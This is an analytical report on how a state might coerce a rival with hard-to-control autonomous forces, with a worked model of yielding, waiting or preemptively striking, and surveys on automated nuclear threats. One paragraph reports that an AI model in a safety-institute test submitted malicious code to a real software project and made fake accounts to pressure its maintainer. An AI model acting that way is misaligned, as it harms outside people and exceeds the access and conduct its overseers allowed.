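# Preemption incentives against a rival's autonomous forces during crises

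## Threats that rest on a risk nobody fully controls

Deterrence means trying to stop a rival from acting by making it expect to lose more than it gains. States have long done this with armies and, since 1945, with nuclear weapons. They might now try to do it with autonomous forces, meaning weapons and supporting systems that can select and attack targets, or escalate a fight, without a further human decision. If a state cannot fully control how its autonomous forces escalate, every crisis near them carries some chance of a disaster that neither government chose. That risk may frighten a rival into giving way, but it may also persuade the rival to destroy or disable the forces before they do any harm.

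The reasoning behind such a threat long predates autonomous forces. It comes from nuclear deterrence theory, where it addressed a specific problem.

### Why a threat of mutual destruction is hard to believe

Suppose two hostile states each have second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Missile submarines are the standard example, because an attacker that hits every airfield and silo still faces the boats that were at sea. Each state can threaten to make its rival lose more in any war than the rival could hope to gain, but a state that carried out this threat would bring on its own destruction. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2003) asks why anyone should believe such a threat, and why the two arsenals do not cancel each other out.

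The doubt is reasonable. Suppose the rival seizes a small island. The defender's leaders must then choose between losing the island and losing their cities, and everyone can guess that they would rather lose the island.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) started from the ordinary rule that a threatener must say he *will* act. If he says only that he *may* act, he admits that the choice is still his, and the rival will expect him to spare himself when the moment comes. Schelling then described an exception, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener still may or may not act, but "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control." The uncertainty has to come from something outside his control: an accident, a third party, a flaw in how decisions are made, or a process that nobody quite understands.

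Schelling's main example was inadvertent war. In a crisis both sides put their forces on alert, and each has reason to react quickly because the other may strike first. False alarms, mechanical failures, panic and misread intentions become more dangerous. A Soviet government could therefore be deterred from an aggressive move if it believed the move would make war more likely, whatever either side intended, even if it did not believe that an American president would deliberately choose nuclear war in reply.

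A threat of this kind is also less dangerous to make. If a state promises certain war and the rival advances anyway, the state must either start the war or be exposed as bluffing. In Schelling's example, a state that has threatened only a one-in-twenty chance of war can carry out the threat and still have nineteen-to-one odds of avoiding war. The threat is weaker, however, because anything that makes the gamble safer for the threatener also makes it safer for the rival.

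A government cannot create the risk just by announcing it. Schelling remarks that nobody can simply tell an enemy that they were 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and are 7 per cent ready today. The government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as adopting a menacing posture or bringing in new weapons. Ideally it cannot reverse what it has done, so that only the rival's withdrawal will calm things down. Schelling pictured trip wires across the rival's path, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of an explosion rises with each wire the rival crosses.

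Two more of his observations apply directly to autonomous forces. Such a threat can arise without anyone planning it, as a by-product of precautions a state took for other reasons. The threat also persists after a rival ignores it. If the rival presses on and no war follows, it has learned little about the danger, much as a person who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the game is safe.

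### Resolve, and when crises happen

Bargaining by raising a shared risk of disaster until one side gives way is called brinkmanship. Powell thinks the word has misled people by suggesting recklessness. In his account, a state in such a crisis faces a series of terrible choices between quitting and reluctantly holding on a little longer, at somewhat greater risk, in the hope that the other side will find the situation too dangerous and back down. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's reading of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which leading officials believed that nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision to start one, accepted some risk of it, and consciously used that risk to limit Soviet options.

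What decides such a contest is resolve, which Powell defines as the largest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that a state will run in order to prevail. A little arithmetic shows where such a number could come from. Let W be the value to a state of prevailing, A the value of backing down and D the value of disaster, with W the best of the three and D the worst. If the state must run a total risk r in order to win, holding on is worth (1 − r)W + rD. The state should hold on as long as that exceeds A, so the most risk it will accept is

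R = (W − A) / (W − D).

If W is 10, A is 0 and D is −190, resolve is 5 per cent. If backing down becomes humiliating, so that A falls to −10, resolve doubles to 10 per cent. If instead the disaster becomes twice as bad, resolve drops to about 2.6 per cent. These changes match Powell's verbal account, in which resolve rises with the value of winning and the cost of giving in, and falls as the possible catastrophe grows.

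He also shows that crises arise only when the balance of resolve is uncertain. Suppose that one state's resolve is 5 per cent, the other's is 10, and both know it. The less resolute state knows that its rival will always push harder and that it would eventually have to back down, so it never starts to escalate. The same holds if neither knows the exact figures but both know whose is larger. When they don't know whose is larger, each may think itself the more determined and escalate because it expects the other to quit.

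This result weakens the case for using autonomous forces as a threat, because they add risk for both sides. When both sides already know which state is more resolute, that state can prevail without them. The forces would matter mainly when the two governments have misjudged each other, which is also when a crisis is most likely to last long enough for something to go wrong.

### The vocabulary of striking first

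Preemption is attacking because one believes that an enemy attack, or an uncontrolled escalation, is imminent. A state preempts if it sinks its rival's armed drone boats on the night they leave harbour because it fears they will attack by morning. A preventive attack is made to avoid a worse position later, when no danger is imminent. Bombing the shipyard two years before the first boat is ready would be preventive.

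First-strike advantage is how much better a state does in a war it starts than in one its rival starts. If an air force expects to keep 80 of its 100 aircraft by attacking first, but only 30 if its rival attacks first, its first-strike advantage is 50 aircraft.

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. Two fleets of well-hidden missile submarines come close to it, since neither can find and sink the other. Missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads weaken it, because one of them can threaten several of the enemy's missiles in their silos. Altmann and Sauer, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), give these missiles as a leading Cold War example of a destabilising weapon. The missiles increased the fear of a first strike, and with it the pressure to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack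 but before the warheads land 10 to 30 minutes later. Altmann and Sauer also quote a 1985 definition from the US Office of Technology Assessment, which counted a weapon as destabilising if it added incentives "to attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information."

Schelling had argued by 1960 that a threat of destruction deters only if it implies a promise to hold back if the enemy complies. He also argued that a state too capable of surprise attack makes that promise hard to believe, and may lead its enemy to strike first for fear of being disarmed.

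### How autonomous forces could supply the risk

The US military classifies weapons by what the human operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An operator can watch a supervised weapon and stop it. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets with no further human intervention. Autonomous forces in the wider sense also include the supporting software that might move units forward or widen a fight. A simple example of an autonomous force would be a flotilla of drone boats programmed to fire on any vessel that crosses a line at sea.

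The most familiar way for such forces to escape control is simple error. Some defensive weapons have long fired on their own at incoming missiles and mortar shells, because people would react too slowly. Altmann and Sauer point out that these weapons sit at fixed sites or on ships and trailers, aim at inanimate objects, and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits. They expect autonomous weapons to operate for long periods in open and changing surroundings, against targets that include vehicles with people inside, and perhaps to alter their behaviour as they learn. Each of these differences leaves more room for mistakes. If a drone boat mistook a ferry for a landing craft and attacked it during a crisis, two governments would have to explain the deaths of many civilians.

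Autonomous weapons on two sides can also escalate a crisis when both work as designed. For example, if one side's drone turns on a targeting radar, the other side's drone may treat this as the start of an attack and fire, and the first side's remaining drones may fire back. Altmann and Sauer report a related worry that autonomous weapons could destroy their own side's forces faster than any human could step in. They note that this gives commanders a reason to keep people involved in decisions. But militaries also have strong reasons to remove them. A weapon that needs no radio link avoids the delay between an operator's command and the weapon's response, and it is harder to jam or hijack, though also harder to call back. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things faster than human reaction, such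 as cyber or electronic warfare, but conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider.

The remaining possibility is that a system functions well but pursues something its state did not intend. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a non-military AI model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the incident that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and reported that no harm resulted.

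A state uses manufactured risk when it deliberately creates or tolerates a chance of uncontrolled escalation to pressure a rival. Autonomous forces seem well suited to this because their owner can truthfully say that it cannot guarantee what they will do. Whether people find automated threats more believable is a separate question, which researchers have begun to test with surveys.

### What militaries field at the end of 2026

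Militaries now use a lot of automation but, as far as public sources show, little full autonomy. Lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. US policy does not prohibit them, and senior officials have not confirmed whether the country has any. The best evidence of actual practice comes from Ukraine, where the defence-technology cluster Brave1 and the defence ministry tested drones from seven makers. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and finish the attack without the pilot. Six of the seven makers passed, according to První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026). Brave1 said successful AI-guided hits had grown tenfold since January, but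 an operator still decides whether to switch the mode on. Evidence of fuller autonomy is thinner. A Ukrainian developer told *New Scientist* that in an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier, drones that had lost contact with their operators found and attacked targets by themselves, killing Russian soldiers. Сизов (2026) relayed the account in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* and added that such drones are not in wide use. In November, activists also described a few instances in conflict zones but no widespread rollout, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). No state is publicly known to have adopted uncontrollable escalation as a policy.

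Official US policy points the opposite way. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its commander's intentions must break off or seek further input from an operator. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The same month, a Senate committee approved draft legislation that would require human supervision and a means of intervening, and would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Its passage was uncertain. The UN talks ended with an agreement to continue until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules.

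Autonomous forces are growing faster than the rules for them. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command with an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), although Congress must still authorise it. *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, already tells American forces to assume that they "will be hunted by autonomous systems." None of this amounts to manufactured risk, but Schelling's point about by-products still applies. A state that buys speed and numbers for ordinary military reasons may end up with a force that it cannot wholly restrain, and its rivals will notice. The Soviet Perimeter system, a partly automated arrangement for nuclear retaliation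 if an attack killed the leadership, is only a partial precedent from the Cold War.

The nuclear theory may not fully carry over to autonomous forces. In Powell's account, a state in a brinkmanship crisis can only quit or carry on, because neither side can protect itself by attacking the other's weapons. Drones parked on an airstrip are easier to attack than submarines, and a rival may believe that it can remove the danger by bombing them, jamming them or breaking into the network that runs them. It is therefore unclear whether such a risk would make the rival yield or attack.

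## The rival's choice between yielding, waiting and striking

The model below adds a third option, attacking the autonomous forces, to the choice between quitting and holding on. It is an illustration made for this report, using ideas from Powell and Schelling. The numbers are invented only to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose a state wants its rival to give up a disputed reef. It surrounds the reef with armed drone boats that pick their own targets, and it cannot be sure of stopping them once a fight begins. The model assumes the rival believes this.

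### Pricing the options

If the rival gives up the reef, it loses c, which covers both the reef and the humiliation. If escalation gets out of control, it loses L, a much larger amount. If it attacks the boats, it loses k whatever the result, because it uses up missiles, may lose aircraft and will have to answer for firing first.

The rival also has to judge three probabilities. While it waits, escalation runs out of control with probability p. If that does not happen, the other side backs down first with probability w. A strike has probability s of leaving nothing able to escalate.

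Yielding simply costs c. Waiting is a gamble. With probability p the rival suffers the disaster and loses L. If it escapes disaster and the other side backs down, it loses nothing. If it escapes disaster but the other side holds firm, it gives up the reef after all and loses c. Its expected loss, meaning the average over many such gambles, is

pL + (1 − p)(1 − w)c.

A strike costs k for certain. If it succeeds, the rival keeps the reef and the danger is over. If anything survives that can escalate, the model assumes the worst and the rival loses L as well. The expected loss is

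k + (1 − s)L.

Let L be 100, c 10, k 2 and w 0.5. If p is only 0.02, the rival's expected loss is 6.9 if it waits, 7 if it strikes with a 95 per cent chance of success, and 10 if it yields. It therefore waits, though striking is only very slightly worse.

Now suppose that the threatening state loosens the boats' instructions and p rises to 0.10. Waiting costs 14.5, and the rival should stop waiting. What it does instead depends on s. If s is 0.95, a strike still costs 7 and the rival attacks. If s is 0.90, a strike costs 12 and the rival gives up the reef for 10. The switch comes where a strike and a concession cost the same, at

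s = 1 − (c − k) / L,

which is 0.92 here.

The probability p does not appear in that formula, so the threatening state can raise the risk to stop its rival from waiting, but not to make it yield rather than strike. Raising p from 0.10 to 0.30 would only make waiting far worse. The size of the demand does affect whether the rival yields or strikes. If the rival would lose 20 instead of 10 by yielding, the switch falls to 0.82, so it will attack with less confidence of success. If it would lose only 2, even a perfect strike would do no better than yielding. A state that worries about an attack on its boats might therefore do better to demand less than to make the boats more frightening.

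Waiting beats yielding in this example as long as p is below about 5.3 per cent. The rival's resolve, which Powell defines as the most risk a state would run if it were sure to win, is 10 per cent. It should yield at a lower risk than that because waiting gives it only an even chance of winning. The effect is stronger in Powell's own model. In one of his examples, a state with a resolve of 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, because each extra bit of risk only slightly raises the chance that the opponent will yield.

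When p is 0.10 and s is 0.90, striking is better than waiting, but the rival does not strike because it can still yield. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) reached a similar but more general result. He studied games that are completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage, and he concluded that analysts had paid too much attention to that advantage alone.

Bell and Macdonald, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), sort crises between nuclear powers along similar lines, by whether either side has strong reasons to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. In their view, the Cuban missile crisis combined poor control with little reason to go first, which made it a contest of resolve. When control is poor and the reasons to go first are strong, they call the crisis a "firestorm", and they expect a future crisis between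 the United States and North Korea to be one. They consider this the most dangerous type, because it could turn nuclear without much warning and the fear of this tempts both sides to preempt. They were writing about nuclear first use, but drone boats that are hard to control and easy to destroy would create much the same combination by giving the rival a high p and a high s. Armed submersibles that the rival could not find would have a low s, and a crisis over them would be more like the Cuban missile crisis.

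### When yielding does not end the danger

The discussion so far has assumed that the rival is safe once it yields. It may not be if the forces are truly uncontrollable. The threatening state might accept the reef and order its boats home, but some of them might never receive the order.

Suppose that a 5 per cent chance of disaster remains after the rival yields. The expected loss from yielding now is 10 plus 5 per cent of 100, or 15. The expected loss from waiting is 16.75, because a rival that waits in vain ends up with the same 15. (That figure assumes that the danger ends if the other side backs down. If it doesn't, the expected loss from waiting is 19.) A strike with s at 0.90 still has an expected loss of 12, which now makes it the best choice. The switch falls from 0.92 to 0.87, or one point for each percentage point of risk that remains after yielding.

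| Case | Yield | Wait | Strike | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.02, s = 0.95 | 10 | 6.9 | 7 | Wait |
| p = 0.10, s = 0.95 | 10 | 14.5 | 7 | Strike |
| p = 0.10, s = 0.90 | 10 | 14.5 | 12 | Yield |
| p = 0.10, s = 0.90, and a risk of 0.05 remains after yielding | 15 | 16.75 | 12 | Strike |

The rival strikes here because the threat lacks the implied promise of restraint that Schelling thought every threat needs. Political scientists call this the assurance problem. A threat works only if the target expects to be safe once it complies.

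Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and threatens to harass American forces if it refuses. The researchers varied which country was stronger in the region and whether China had kept to an earlier settlement with Vietnam or had gone back to press for more. Respondents were more willing to accept the demand when both the threat and the assurance were credible. Greater Chinese power made the threat more credible but the assurance less so, and a record of restraint made the assurance more credible.

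These were ordinary citizens rather than leaders, and the story contained no autonomous weapons. Still, the result about power suggests that a more formidable autonomous flotilla could also make a state's promises harder to believe. A record of restraint would solve only part of this problem. It might persuade the rival that the government will not return next year with another demand. This would make yielding more attractive, because a rival that expects each concession to bring another equal demand with a probability of one half faces an expected loss of 20 from yielding, rather than 10. But a government's record cannot show that a boat with a broken radio will turn round.

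In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly describes an assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a threat credible undermine the promise not to carry it out. Even a state that means to keep its promise can lose control of the punishment. In 1940 a German commander outside Rotterdam threatened to destroy the city from the air and had bombers readied. His order to hold off reached the air base late. The bombers arrived just as the city surrendered, and they dropped sixty tons of ordnance.

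Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines a similar failure with machines. In one scenario, the United States and China are fighting in the South China Sea. The United States orders a few stealthy autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet, and each side then destroys much of the other's communications. Two weeks later, the United Nations brokers a ceasefire. One of the submersibles, which has no way of learning about it, sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot call the submersibles off until they have replaced their satellites, and China breaks off the talks. The scenario is invented, but it does not depend on a malfunction, because the submersible correctly carries out its last order.

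Pauly's account of Japan in 1941 gives some idea of how a government might behave if it expected this. The United States had cut off the oil on which Japan depended. On 28 August the Japanese ambassador offered significant concessions, and on 3 September President Roosevelt answered with two more conditions. Japan kept negotiating but also prepared for war. In late November, when the ambassador was again ready to settle, Washington added ten further demands. Japanese leaders concluded that nothing they did would end the embargo, and they attacked a country they knew was far stronger. The model gives the same result when yielding offers little relief. If a 50 per cent chance of disaster remained after the rival gave way, yielding would mean a loss of 60, and the rival would prefer a strike with only a 43 per cent chance of success. Pauly concedes that no theory of coercion can fully explain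 the decision of a fanatical, militaristic government, so the case is only suggestive.

A target that cannot hit back may refuse to yield. In May 2017 criminals linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a program that locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock them. The victims had little reason to think that paying would work. Pauly reports that only about three hundred had paid after a week. Some of the others may have had backups, but one victim in Shanghai said that payment would not necessarily unlock the files.

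Assurance can also succeed. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. Pauly cites evidence from Russian archives that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was preparing to accept these terms even without the secret deal to remove American missiles from Turkey. This is a minority view among historians of the crisis. If it is right, the pledge worked partly because Kennedy commanded the forces that would have invaded. He could not have made the same pledge about weapons that no longer followed orders.

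Some threats need no promise, because complying removes the danger. Pauly gives the example of a target that can retreat out of range. Drone boats with too little fuel to leave the waters around the reef would come close to this, since a rival that sailed away would be safe from them even if their owner had lost contact. The rival could not escape this way from boats that could cross an ocean and had instructions to hunt warships. Two flotillas might therefore be equally hard to control during a crisis and still give the rival very different reasons to attack.

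### Danger that builds with time, and danger that an attack sets off

The single number p does not distinguish between a danger that builds for as long as the crisis lasts and a force that does nothing until somebody attacks it. This difference affects whether and when a rival attacks.

As a pure case of danger that builds, Schelling imagined a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and if the wrong combination comes up, the box provokes total war. Its owner shows the enemy that the box will run until the enemy meets his demands and that the owner cannot stop it. Schelling explained why threats meant to compel often take this form. A state that only wants to deter can set up its threat and leave the next move to the rival, but a state that wants the rival to leave a reef usually has to start hurting or endangering the rival and continue until it goes. Certain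 disaster would be useless for this purpose because it would destroy both sides, but a small, steady risk of disaster can work.

The owner of the box cannot relent, so w is zero and the rival gains nothing by waiting. Waiting is therefore worse than yielding, however small the daily risk. Schelling thought this made an automatic device less dangerous in one respect, because it gives the rival less reason to prolong the crisis as a test of nerve. That holds if the rival can only yield or wait, but a rival that can reach the box has a reason to destroy it on the first day.

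If the owner can still relent, the rival may wait for a while. Schelling mentions a risk of 1 per cent a week. At that rate the total risk is 4.9 per cent after five weeks and 5.9 per cent after six. The rival in the example will accept about 5.3 per cent, so if its chance of outlasting the owner stayed at one half, it would wait for five weeks but not for six.

A rival that intends to strike has less time. When s is 0.95, its expected loss from striking now is 7. Waiting a week before striking adds a 1 per cent risk of disaster and raises the expected loss to about 7.9. Delay makes sense only if there is at least a 13 per cent chance that the other side will back down during that week. Powell cites the economist Barry Nalebuff's finding that the speed at which danger grows makes no difference in ordinary brinkmanship, because states respond to a faster crisis by quitting sooner and so run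 the same total risk. Once a strike is possible, a faster crisis may instead lead to an earlier attack.

The pressure to strike early is even greater if the force becomes harder to attack safely over time. According to a transcript published by Alpha History, General Marshall Carter told Kennedy on 16 October 1962 that the missiles in Cuba could be operational within two weeks and could then fire on very little notice. An air strike before then would have hit missiles that could not fire back. Kennedy knew this but did not order one, so such a deadline does not make an attack inevitable.

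By contrast, a danger triggered by the attack itself discourages striking, because it lowers s. Suppose the rival's missiles have a 95 per cent chance of destroying every boat they catch unprepared, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the boats detect the attack and fire first. Then s is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855. The expected loss from striking is 16.5, and a rival facing a p of 0.10 gives up the reef instead. It would still yield if a 5 per cent risk remained afterwards, since the expected loss from yielding would then be 15.

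However, a force that is dangerous only when attacked protects itself but puts no pressure on the rival to leave. While nobody attacks it, p is zero, so the rival can stay at the reef and loses 5 by waiting, half of what it would lose by yielding. To get both protection and pressure, the owner needs boats that both become more dangerous every day and react violently to an attack. Such a force is much more frightening to have nearby.

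It is also hard to build a trigger that responds only to attacks. Leys considers placing American autonomous weapons in South Korea with instructions to strike the North if enough North Korean troops cross the border. To make the threat convincing, the weapons would be designed to cut off contact with American commanders at the moment they decided to strike. He warns that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could start the war the weapons were meant to prevent. The risk of such false alarms adds to p, and they can happen before or after the rival yields.

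A trigger discourages an attack only if the rival knows about it. A secret trigger would lower the real value of s but not the rival's estimate of it.

### What the model leaves out

Governments act on the probabilities they believe in. If s is really 0.85 but the rival thinks it is 0.95, the rival will attack expecting to lose 7, when its true expected loss is 17. A similar mistake about p can lead it to wait when the boats are far more dangerous than it thinks. Bell and Macdonald leave most of this subject to later work, but they give the example of the Kargil War, which began in 1999 when Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory in Kashmir. They suggest that Pakistan might have been less willing to do so had it known that conventional forces, in which India was stronger, would decide the outcome.

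A rival may also be unsure of s. Suppose it thinks s is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.81. The average is 0.90, so in the basic case with p at 0.10 it yields and loses 10. If it could first find out which figure was right, it would strike at 0.99 and lose 3, or yield at 0.81 and lose 10, for an expected loss of 6.5. It therefore has a strong reason to probe the flotilla before deciding, by flying aircraft near the boats or testing their radio links, but either could set off the escalation it fears.

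The chance of success, s, is the chance that a strike leaves *nothing* dangerous, so it can be much lower than the share of the force that the strike destroys. If there are 20 boats and the rival has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all 20 is only 36 per cent. To reach the switch at s = 0.92, it would need a chance of about 99.6 per cent against each boat.

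American planners had this difficulty in 1962. They proposed about 250 sorties against the 32 to 36 launchers they had found in Cuba, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. General Maxwell Taylor told Kennedy that they could destroy at best 90 per cent of the known missiles, which were probably no more than 60 per cent of those on the island. The best strike available would therefore probably have destroyed at most a little over half of the missiles in Cuba. On 16 October, the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that they would rather do nothing than limit an air strike to the medium-range missiles, according to University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*.

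The model exaggerates the danger of striking because it assumes that every surviving weapon fires. If survivors escalated only half the time, the loss from a strike with s at 0.90 would be 7 instead of 12, and the switch point would fall to 0.84. The model also assumes that the threatening state does nothing more once it has launched its boats. In reality, that state also faces losses, and it may fear an attack enough to fire first.

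Finally, the model has only one size of disaster, though wars vary in size. Powell similarly treats all nuclear attacks alike. In a later paper, he points out that standard accounts of brinkmanship give military strength almost no role, largely by assumption, although leaders in some real crises seem to have faced a trade-off between using more force and limiting risk. When he adds that trade-off, a challenger uses less force the more likely the defender is to have the greater resolve. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) also models states willing to fight a conventional war over something not worth a deliberate nuclear strike. Their conventional forces affect both the balance of power and the chance that the war turns nuclear.

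The size of the possible disaster matters a great deal for autonomous forces, because drone boats that run out of control might sink several ships without starting a nuclear war. If L is 40 instead of 100, with p still at 0.10 and s at 0.90, the rival's expected loss is 10 from yielding, 8.5 from waiting and 6 from striking. A rival that would have surrendered the reef when L was 100 now attacks, because a failed strike would do it less harm.

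## How much leverage an automated threat buys

In the reef example, the threatening state could make its rival think disaster was more likely just by loosening its boats' instructions. A real rival might not believe the threat, or might believe it and still refuse to give way. There is no historical case of a state using an automated nuclear system to coerce another, so the best evidence comes from surveys about an imaginary crisis. Those surveys grew out of an older dispute about whether nuclear threats work at all.

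### Whether nuclear threats coerce

In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence, in statistics or case studies, that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. They attribute this to the problem Schelling tried to solve, which is that a rival rarely believes a state would launch nuclear weapons to win territory or a concession. Sceptics cite the Kargil War, in which Pakistan hoped its arsenal would make India accept its gains, but India fought anyway.

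Matthew Kroenig argues the opposite in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). He says a state with the superior arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war than its opponent, so it can take more risk in a crisis. This fits the earlier formula, in which resolve rises as the possible disaster shrinks. Other scholars have questioned whether the historical record supports his argument.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott use Schelling's image of two mountaineers tied together at the edge of a cliff to object to Kroenig's argument. They write that Kroenig's superior state wants to cut the rope and then push, and they ask what happens if the knife is blunt, or if the other climber sees it and acts first.

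Automation offers a different answer to Sechser and Fuhrmann's doubt that a person would choose a ruinous launch. A leader who hands the decision to a computer might make the threat believable again, because the computer does not factor in the consequences unless somebody has programmed it to.

### Three threats over Estonia

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The experiments use a hypothetical scenario set in 2030, in which the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend.

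An earlier and longer version of the research, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, circulated as a preprint, describes three forms of the Russian threat:

- **Ambiguous.** Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them, and does not mention nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit, under human control.** Putin says that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. Putin keeps the final decision.
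- **Explicit and automated.** Putin makes the same threat, but an AI system will launch the weapon by itself if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

Study 1, in September 2023, used 800 members of the public. All of them read the ambiguous threat, and then about half read each of the two explicit ones. Study 2, in February 2024, used about 1,060 people. For this study, Schwartz and Horowitz softened the contrast by removing the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. In October 2024, they gave the softer wording to 117 Members of Parliament, who read all three threats, with the two explicit ones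 in random order.

Respondents estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also rated their support for British missile or air strikes across that line, which measured the threat's effectiveness. In another question, they estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO stayed on its own side of the line.

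### What automation changed

In Study 1, respondents put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control, and the chance of accidental use more than 13 points higher. With automation, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent without it. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it after an explicit threat.

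Study 2, which had the larger of the two public samples, confirmed the effect on credibility and on fear of accidents. The difference in effectiveness was in the same direction as before but was not statistically significant, so it may have been chance. The effect on willingness to back down may therefore be small, or it may depend on telling people bluntly that a computer will decide.

The MPs gave a different pattern of answers:

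| Average answer from 117 MPs | Ambiguous | Human control | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental use if NATO does not cross it | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automating the threat barely changed what MPs believed Russia would do, and the small rise in their fear of accidents was not significant. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a net change of ten or eleven people in a sample of 117.

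The size of this effect also depends on how one measures support. When Schwartz and Horowitz divided MPs into those who supported crossing the line and those who did not, support was 13.3 percentage points lower after the automated threat than after the ambiguous one. Most of that drop, nine points, was the difference between the automated threat and the human-controlled one. But on the full seven-point scale, automation accounts for only 0.18 of a total shift of 0.56, or about a third, and the rest came from Putin mentioning nuclear weapons at all.

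Making the threat explicit also affected public opinion. After the ambiguous threat, 35 per cent of respondents thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and 54 per cent supported crossing it. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56 per cent expected nuclear use and 45 per cent supported crossing. Respondents also became less willing to help Estonia by military means that Putin had not forbidden. These results count against the strongest form of Sechser and Fuhrmann's view, because the threat changed opinion even though it was made in support of a conquest. But Sechser and Fuhrmann studied what governments did in real disputes, whereas survey respondents face no consequences for their answers.

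The explicit threats also produced a backlash. Compared with the ambiguous threat, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favour higher military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to increase the backlash, but found no significant difference between the automated and human-controlled threats. They suspect that opinions were already too close to the end of the scale to move much further. A state in a crisis might discount the backlash anyway, since a rival's new military spending takes years to matter.

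In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the changes they found "meaningful but modest". They report there that credibility among the public rose by over 13 points, rather than 12.3. The higher figure may come from Study 2, since they mention a sample of over 1,000 citizens.

### Why MPs backed down without believing more

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The first is that an MP might give the same best guess of 39 per cent for both threats but feel much less sure of it when a computer is in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with it. If the worst outcome is nuclear war, that extra doubt could make backing down look wiser. The second is that an MP who votes to abandon an ally may find it easier to defend the decision to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine.

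Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, had suggested something close to the second explanation. If the danger comes from a process outside both governments, the crisis is less a test of their wills, and a government loses less status by stepping back. The experiments did not test either explanation directly.

The answers about accidents make the result harder to explain. A threat should work by making defiance more dangerous than compliance. In Study 1, automation raised the perceived danger of crossing the line by 12.3 points, but it raised the perceived danger of *not* crossing it by over 13, so the gap did not grow. Among MPs, the gap was 12.2 points under human control and 10.9 under automation. People who compared only these two risks would have had no new reason to hold back, so respondents probably held back for some other reason, such as dread, doubt or political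 cover.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might help the threatening state by making its target more willing to back down. Backing down for that reason makes sense only if NATO expects Russia to switch the system off once NATO stands aside, so Russia again faces the problem of assuring NATO that it will.

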